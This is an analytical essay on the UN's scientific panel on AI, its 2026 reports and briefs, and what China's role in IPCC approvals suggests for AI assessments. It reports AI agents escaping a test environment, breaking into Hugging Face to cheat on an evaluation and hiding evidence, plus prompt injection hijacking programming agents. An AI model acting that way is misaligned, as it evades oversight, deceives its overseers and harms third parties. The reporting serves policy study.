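Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, replied that developing countries need a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI. Spain's representative argued that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. Guterres later answered the charge of overreach more directly, telling the panel that AI will shape peace and security, human rights and development, which are the UN's business. That answer is awkward for this panel, because the ban on military subjects excludes the part of AI most relevant to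 peace and security.

The timing of the American objection also weakens it. The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, although UN records show that at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a different text and was alone in opposing it. The following February, its representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted", so the membership may have been part of the problem, but an objection about overreach would have been just as valid in August.

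The panel's defenders have the stronger argument on regulation, since its members write no rules and declined to recommend any in Geneva. They have a weaker answer to the worry that a body appointed by 193 governments will say what most of those governments want to hear. Whether it does depends on the text, which two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, helped to write despite their government's vote.

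### Song Haitao and Wang Jian

The panel's two members from China are less prominent in the debate about AI risk than Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi. Song Haitao works at a university and a research institute in Shanghai. Wang Jian belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state academy that advises the government, and is best known for founding the cloud-computing business of Alibaba, which develops leading open-weight models.

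Neither man appears to have commented publicly on the panel's findings about frontier risk. The September press release quotes Bengio and an Australian member, Qinghua Lu. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the July report with statements from Bengio, his co-chair Maria Ressa and Guterres, but quoted neither Chinese member.

The panel does not say which members wrote each section, so readers cannot tell what Song or Wang drafted. In the July report, the panel says Chinese developers gave open-source AI "a powerful impetus" through the Qwen and DeepSeek models, and it cites an index of AI governance by Zeng Yi and colleagues. But any member who follows the field could have added either point. Zeng, by contrast, claimed that he had changed the interim edition of the Report. If the panel named the people who led each of its seven subject areas, readers would know where to look for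 a Chinese contribution.

### What the panel reported in July

The members had about three months between their first meeting and the preliminary report. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online.

The panel relies mostly on published test scores to assess capabilities. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. AI agents did better than human researchers on AI engineering tasks of up to two hours, though they succeeded less often on eight-hour ones. The panel calls the agent results a lower bound because models had improved since the tests.

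In its executive summary, the panel warns that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also doubts that human review solves the problem, since adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the result. People are most useful where a task is uncertain, needs ethical judgement or produces results that no program can check. The panel wants inspectors to be able to measure human oversight, including whether a person can step in and whether they can reverse what an agent has done.

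The evidence on misuse is strongest for hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash a machine with two malformed packets. Firefox's developers, who had been fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month, fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. Agents are also targets. Attackers got programming agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents and code that the agents read.

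The panel gives more space to concentration in AI than the Report does. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Single suppliers dominate several steps in making advanced chips, and private companies produced 91% of 2025's notable models. The panel warns that dependent countries face "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". It names no government there, but Chinese officials describe American export controls in similar terms.

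This breadth is the main difference in scope from the Report, whose 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier. The panel also covers benefits, such as a programme in India that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The programme saved patients' sight because a care network was already in place to treat them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, defended the wider scope in an interview with Goldberg, a journalist who covers the UN, arguing that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories. The panel's work will therefore be more useful to a health ministry, and the Report more useful to an official deciding when a company may release a frontier model.

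### The brief on Hugging Face

The panel returned to the subject of control on 21 September, in a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel's members explain that the incident differs from an ordinary software failure because greater competence reduces an AI system's random mistakes but makes a system with the wrong goal better at pursuing it. According to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents escaped the test environment to reach the internet as a step towards their goal of cheating on an evaluation and hiding the evidence.

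The panel gives two interpretations of the incident. In the "default interpretation", OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all contributed. Better engineering would fix these failures. The more serious possibility is that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. In that case, a safeguard that works today may fail once an agent understands it well enough to plan around it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

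Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: an AI system has the wrong goal, is able to pursue it, and operates in an environment that allows it to do so. He said all three had now occurred together outside the laboratory. Seven months earlier, the Report, which he also chairs, had stated that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different definitions of loss of control. The panel defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The Report's definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Agents that ignored their operators for a weekend could therefore meet the panel's definition but not the Report's. Governments now have two different thresholds from bodies with the same chair, while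 American and Chinese officials are trying to decide what counts as an incident.

On the day the brief came out, several panel members also warned against alarmism, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A reporter had asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI's own developers think it might wipe out humanity within a few years. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. These remarks do not contradict the brief, but a reader may give Barral's less weight because her employer builds AI systems.

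### Open models, Bridgetown and 2027

The second brief, published on 22 November, covers how countries can benefit from AI without frontier models. Xinhua reported that the panel considers good local data the most reusable investment and currently the scarcest. A country with such data can adapt a language model at modest cost on rented computers.

The panel added that countries can in this way "sidestep many AI risks". This is true of the risk that a country depends on one foreign supplier who could cut off access, but much less true of the risks in the September brief, since a hospital that runs a small local model is just as exposed to an attack by somebody else's AI agents. The July report had also warned that retraining an open model can remove its safeguards, and that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data.

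The first brief appeared just before the Assembly's annual debate, and the second just before the UN summit in Bridgetown. According to Global Issues, the summit's organisers expected about 150 participants, including panel members, and planned no negotiated outcome. Norway and Finland had meanwhile issued a call, signed by 32 states and the European Commission, to control frontier models.

Gill told Goldberg that he wanted the summit to clarify what a shared approach to managing risk would include, such as common terminology, comparable evaluations and an exchange of information about serious incidents and near misses. The panel could supply much of the terminology. Its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Switzerland will host an AI summit the following month, and Gill also sees the G20 summit in Manchester that December as a chance for governments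 to act.

### Has the UN setting softened the findings?

The panel answers to 193 governments, which could lead it to soften its warnings. Comparing the July report with the 2026 edition of the Report gives mixed evidence that it did.

| Subject | The Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities | Current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk | UN panel |
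| Hacking ability | An agent found 77% of the flaws in a competition | A model found flaws that had survived for decades | UN panel |
| Who uses AI in attacks | Criminals and state-linked groups | "Criminals and bad actors" | The Report |
| Biological weapons | Developers could not rule out helping novices | AI lowers the expertise needed, to an unclear extent | Similar |
| Human extinction | Experts disagree on whether it is plausible | Not discussed | The Report |

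The panel used stronger language about control and hacking than the Report did. This may only reflect later evidence, since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, after the Report had gone to press. The UN setting therefore did not prevent strong findings, but the comparison does not show that it encouraged them.

The clearest sign of softening is in how the panel writes about governments. Its references include Anthropic's account of an "AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", in which the alleged attackers had the backing of the Chinese state. The panel mentions no state and cites the account only to show that open models can help people write malware. The account does not support that point, since the attackers used Anthropic's own closed tool. Elsewhere the panel writes of "private actors" and "non-State actors". Members from China, Russia and Iran may have resisted anything more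 pointed, or the drafters may have avoided the subject without being asked. The ban on military topics may also have made the drafters cautious about espionage, or they may have been careless because they had three months to write the whole report.

The same ban limits what the panel can say about biology, because it keeps the panel from discussing state weapons programmes. The panel also says nothing about extinction, so readers get neither side of a dispute that the Report sets out. On this evidence, working at the UN has made the panel less specific and less willing to accuse governments, but it has not led the panel to make frontier AI sound safer.

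### Money, interests and a shared chair

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes such bodies as a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want an assessment that accounts for political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence to write a credible one. The panel has so far shown outsiders little about how it keeps that balance.

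Tucker and colleagues make the most detailed complaint, noting that the panel names its four donors but not how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions, and that it published no declarations of its members' interests with the report. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. They point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and that the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

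The promise to take no instructions does not resolve this objection, because a member can keep it and still own shares in an AI company or advise one. Barral's post is publicly known, but other members may have interests that are not public. Ukraine had already raised the issue in February, when it said that the Russian member had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Declarations of interests would let readers judge such cases and would take the panel almost no effort.

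The panel says little about states. Funding is a poor explanation for this in China's case, because China is not a donor. Tucker and colleagues would still prefer a pooled fund, so that no government's contribution can be traced to a particular product. They also want to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which is housed in a UN office that promotes its own policies.

Their criticism of the evidence is also partly right. The panel warns that society depends on developers' own safety tests, but it relies on Anthropic for much of its evidence about hacking. However, Firefox's makers confirmed the flaws in their own browser, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. The critics see the influence of members' research in the parts of the report on catastrophic risk, but that research shaped other parts too. The passages on neglected languages draw on a study that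 the Finnish member, Anna Korhonen, co-wrote, and the explanation of why chatbots state falsehoods fluently comes from a paper by the German member Bernhard Schölkopf.

Finally, the critics object that the panel dwells on the inadequacy of untested governance frameworks when it could build on laws already in force, including China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. They fear that governments will improvise instead, and cite an American order of June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days.

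Bengio's position raises a separate problem. The panel's members elected him co-chair, and few people know the evidence better. But the panel cites the 2026 Report in at least seven places, for claims ranging from the evidence dilemma to the weakness of current governance. It also lists the Report twice in its references, under different numbers, which makes one source look like two. Where the two documents agree, governments should count them as roughly one assessment.

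As a result, even though Beijing prefers the UN as the main channel, Chinese officials are now receiving through the panel much of what a British-commissioned team had already written. If the panel wants its 2027 report to count as a second opinion on frontier risk, it could give the frontier-risk chapter to members who did not work on the Report, such as Song and Wang.

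## What China's part in IPCC approval shows

No AI assessment has yet required the Chinese government to approve its wording. The closest precedent is in climate science, where Chinese scientists have helped write the IPCC's reports for decades and Chinese officials have then negotiated the summaries with other governments. Records of those negotiations show which kinds of findings a government can get removed.

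### How governments approve a summary

The IPCC has 195 member countries and three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Governments agree on an outline for each group's report and nominate authors, who review published research without pay. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the third. Before the final session in 2007, the physical science authors had worked through more than 30,000 comments.

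Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without the line-by-line discussion they give the summary. According to the IPCC (2024), acceptance means that the text is "comprehensive, objective and balanced". The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. Under the IPCC's rules, review editors make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain.

Government delegates must approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with authors in the room to explain the evidence. Authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. If talks stall, the chairs send the sentence to a smaller group, and a country that still disagrees can put its objection in a footnote. After approval, the authors may change the chapters only to make minor corrections or keep them consistent with the summary.

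The authors can veto only what the summary states. If delegates delete a true sentence, the remaining text still doesn't contradict the chapters, so the authors have much less power to restore the sentence.

### Chinese co-chairs and Chinese delegates

Each working group has two co-chairs, who guide the drafting and run the approval session. A Chinese scientist has co-chaired the physical science group for at least four assessments in a row. Qin Dahe held the post for the fourth and fifth, Zhai Panmao for the sixth, and Zhang Xiaoye holds it for the seventh. The head of China's weather service put the number of Chinese authors to date at over 100, according to the *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that attends UN environmental talks.

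China also sends a delegation to the approval session to speak for the government. A Chinese co-chair can therefore preside over the session while the Chinese delegation tries to weaken the text, as Qin did in 2007.

### Paris and Brussels, 2007

The physical science group met in Paris that January, with Qin and the American scientist Susan Solomon as co-chairs. The authors' draft stated that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. The previous assessment had used "likely", which means above 66%.

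China and Saudi Arabia asked for "likely" or for a qualified form of "very likely", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 January* (2007). The IPCC authors and fourteen countries opposed them. The fourteen included Argentina and Kenya as well as the United States, Japan and several European countries, so the dispute was not between rich and poor countries. China had also asked for a reference to the uncertainty of climate models. The delegates kept "very likely" and settled on a footnote stating that "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies".

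China and Saudi Arabia had more success opposing a comparison between human activity and the sun. The draft stated that human activity had probably changed the Earth's energy balance at least five times as much as the sun had. The two countries argued that the confidence levels of the two estimates could not be compared. Japan's delegate asked why the authors had written five rather than ten, since their best estimates were 1.6 and 0.12 watts per square metre, a ratio of about 13. The authors replied that they had allowed for the margins of error. Late on the last night, when there was still no agreement, Solomon proposed removing the comparison, and everyone accepted. The approved summary still gave both estimates, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

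Some of China's objections were scientifically sound. When Canada, Germany and Switzerland wanted to add that warming was accelerating, China, New Zealand and South Africa answered that temperatures vary from decade to decade, and the authors sided with them. China also gave up its last objection, to a comparison with sea levels 125,000 years ago, so that the session could finish.

The authors fared worse in Brussels in April, when the group on impacts met. They had "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting many natural systems. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007* (2007) records that China, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted "high confidence" because, its delegate said, scientists in his delegation disagreed with the authors. France, Germany, Britain, the United States and others backed the authors, who asked to record a formal protest.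 One author, Cynthia Rosenzweig, walked out, according to Fox News' *Scientists*, an AP report.

The American delegation then suggested keeping the sentence and deleting the confidence level. Japan and the authors wanted a footnote giving the authors' view, but the final text has neither the confidence level nor the footnote. "The authors lost," one scientist said in The Jerusalem Post's *Global warming conference approves report on climate change*. According to the newspaper, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia raised the most objections. Some narrower findings under the disputed sentence kept their confidence levels.

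The sentence in Paris was backed by a defined probability, and many governments defended it while there was still time to argue. In Brussels, delegates negotiated through the night and still disagreed on the last morning. Martin Parry, the British co-chair, acknowledged that they cut some passages because they ran out of time to resolve them. This kind of deadline gives an advantage to the side that is more willing to leave without a summary.

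Governments also caught mistakes in Brussels. China questioned a claim that "more than 90%" of 29,000 sets of observations were consistent with warming, and after the authors explained their data, the delegates agreed on "more than 89%". India objected to wording that Himalayan glaciers would disappear, and the summary said "recede" instead. The full report kept a claim that they could vanish by 2035, which the IPCC had to disown in 2010.

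### The graph that disappeared in Berlin

At the mitigation group's meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed a graph of greenhouse gas emissions by countries' income from the draft summary, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. The breakdown by income stayed in the full report, including its Technical Summary.

Countries could object to the graph without disputing its figures. The UN climate convention of 1992 put the main duty to cut emissions on a fixed list of developed countries, which does not include China. Sorting countries by current income would have placed China and Brazil in the upper-middle-income group and Saudi Arabia in the high-income group. According to Global Issues' *IPCC Climate Report Calls for “Major Institutional Change”* (2014), some rich countries wanted these finer categories to replace "developed" and "developing". Developing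 countries saw this as an attempt to shift responsibility onto them.

It is less clear who demanded the deletion. Writing in The Third Pole, Shreekant Gupta, a coordinating lead author, attributes the objection to developing countries in general, relying on newspaper reports. The Center for American Progress explains why Saudi Arabia, China and Brazil might have wanted the graph removed, but a motive does not show that China asked for its removal. The Berlin session is therefore good evidence that governments delete comparisons between countries, but weaker evidence about China's role.

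The IPCC published governments' written comments on the final draft, including China's, which open by thanking the authors. Researchers can check these comments for any Chinese objection to the graph, but they can't check Zeng Yi's suggestions for the AI Report, which remain private.

### The dispute over the timetable

Since January 2024, governments have argued about when the seventh assessment should appear. They are due to review progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028, so a report published in 2029 would come too late. The European Union, Japan and many small island states are among those that want the reports in time for the review. China has been among the countries asking for more time.

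The third attempt to settle the question took place in Hangzhou in February 2025. The IPCC's staff had proposed approving all three reports between May and July 2028. China, Saudi Arabia and India strongly objected, while South Africa and Kenya asked for more talks, according to delegates quoted by Changemakr Asia. They argued that a short schedule would leave out developing-country research that had not yet been published, the Third World Network reports. China and others suggested finishing the three reports between July 2028 and April 2029, according to Energy Tracker Asia.

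China was also the host, and its officials brokered an interim deal that let the search for authors begin. The meeting ran more than 30 hours over, and many of the smallest delegations had gone home by the time it ended. The United States was absent for the first time in the IPCC's history. China's climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, praised the IPCC's work but also wanted it to support "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle of the climate treaty that cannot be tested scientifically. The Group of 77 similarly asked the UN's AI panel for advice aimed at fair access.

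Two more sessions, in Lima and Bangkok, ended without a timetable. Carbon Brief reports that China was one of several countries that objected in Bangkok when the timetable was missing from the provisional agenda. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven options to four but could not choose one. Two of the four would deliver everything in 2028, one would leave the mitigation report until February 2029, and one would leave both later reports until 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session, which had not agreed on a budget either, and set aside 1 to 3 December to resume it online.

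Accounts of China's position in Addis Ababa differ. ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026), an AFP story from the opening day, names China with Saudi Arabia and India among those pushing for 2029. But Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), which draws on the Bulletin's record, lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus, but not China, as supporting 2029 for two of the reports. China may have softened its position, since AFP also reports that it was considering a bid to host the 2028 climate summit. It may also have left other countries to argue for 2029.

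The case for delay has some merit. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, argues in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Authors from poorer countries often struggle to take time off for unpaid work. But the group of least developed countries, which includes many of the states with the fewest scientists, complained about the delay. Zambia proposed avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support, which would address much of Kimutai's concern without pushing the work past 2028. The argument is weaker when China makes it than when Kenya does, because China has no shortage of climate researchers.

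The dispute has not changed any findings, and the authors have continued drafting. But a government that fears a report's effect on a negotiation can get much of what it wants by delaying the report, without changing its text. A critic in bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), who has taken part in the IPCC for over three decades, calls this use of the consensus rule a "procedural brake". Supporters of the later dates reply that tying the science to a diplomatic deadline politicises it.

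### Does approval bind governments or let them delete?

The argument for approval is that a government cannot easily dismiss a finding it has accepted sentence by sentence. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the approved versions, and write that the procedure "builds joint ownership" of knowledge by scientists and governments. They also found that summaries generally grow by 17% or more during government review and approval. The findings in a longer summary could still be weaker, because a summary can lose a graph but gain length from added qualifications.

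On the most important finding, China's record supports the case for government approval. In 2007 its delegation accepted that warming was "unequivocal" and very likely due mostly to human activity, after trying to weaken the second point. After that, Chinese officials could no longer present that conclusion as foreign. The IPCC's findings later contributed to the Paris Agreement's aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C.

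But a government's sense of ownership over approved text can lapse. The United States defended the authors' wording in Paris but did not attend the Hangzhou meeting 18 years later. Approved text has no legal force, and it commits a new government only as far as that government cares about being consistent with earlier ones.

Critics can point to the solar comparison, the confidence level and the income graph, as well as the 2023 summary, which the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. In the 2007 and 2014 cases, the science still appeared in an approved figure, the narrower findings or the full report. Deletion therefore mainly reduces how many people read a finding, which is still serious because ministers read summaries.

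Both judgements are right, but about different sentences in the summary. Approval protects a central claim that many governments are willing to defend, but it protects comparisons between countries much less well, because they give some government a reason to object and the summary still makes sense without them.

### What governments would do to AI findings

The best-known proposals for an "IPCC for AI" draw more on the IPCC's review of research than on its approval procedure. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI modeled on the IPCC, and the panel became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an independent body of experts to inform governments about AI.

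If governments had to approve AI findings, the sides would differ from those in the climate talks, where China has resisted findings that could increase its duty to cut emissions. China already warns about loss of control in its own AI guidance, so its delegates might defend a finding on that risk while American delegates attacked it as an excuse for regulation. The table lists the findings that governments would probably dispute most, judging by the climate disputes and by what each government has said about AI.

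| Finding in the Report or the UN panel's work | Likely objectors | Climate precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The United States has far more of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters than China | Either country | Income graph, Berlin |
| State-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks | China, Russia, possibly the United States | Income graph, Berlin |
| Models rate countries with tight media control more favourably | China, Russia | Income graph, Berlin |
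| Open-weight models can be misused after release | China, possibly the United States | Confidence level, Brussels |
| Current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control | United States | "Very likely", Paris |

The first three make or invite claims about particular states, and a summary would still make sense without them. The UN panel already avoids naming states behind cyberattacks, although no government can edit its text. The sentence on oversight might stay in if enough countries without frontier developers defended it, as Argentina and Kenya helped defend "very likely".

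Scientists writing an AI assessment would have a harder time defending their evidence. In Brussels, the IPCC authors could explain how they had chosen 29,000 of about 80,000 sets of observations from 577 published studies. The Report's finding that new models might help novices make biological weapons relies on decisions three companies made after tests that outsiders cannot fully check. A Chinese delegate could fairly object to relying on an American company's account. An American delegate might have seen the company's data but be unable to share it. Either could say, as China's delegate did in 2007, that scientists at home disagreed, and the authors would often have no evidence they could show in reply.

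Speed is an even greater obstacle. By October 2026, the argument over the IPCC's timetable had lasted 33 months. At the average rate the Report gives for the period since 2019, the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles more than four times in 33 months. Suppose that in February 2026 governments had approved the Report's sentence that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. After the attack on Hugging Face that July, scientists who wanted to revise the sentence would have needed another session, and any government that preferred the old wording could have refused to change it. The UN panel published its brief on the attack about ten weeks after it happened, and could hardly have done so if 193 governments had needed to agree on the text first.

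Government approval would suit definitions better than findings. A definition of loss of control, for example, changes slowly and does not depend on a company's private data. China and the United States also need one for their incident channel. They could approve the definition line by line and leave scientists to judge which systems meet it.

If governments ever insist on approving the findings too, Japan's proposal in Brussels would be a good rule. Delegates could still remove a confidence level or a comparison, but a footnote would have to give the authors' original judgement, so a government would gain little by deleting a finding it wanted to hide.
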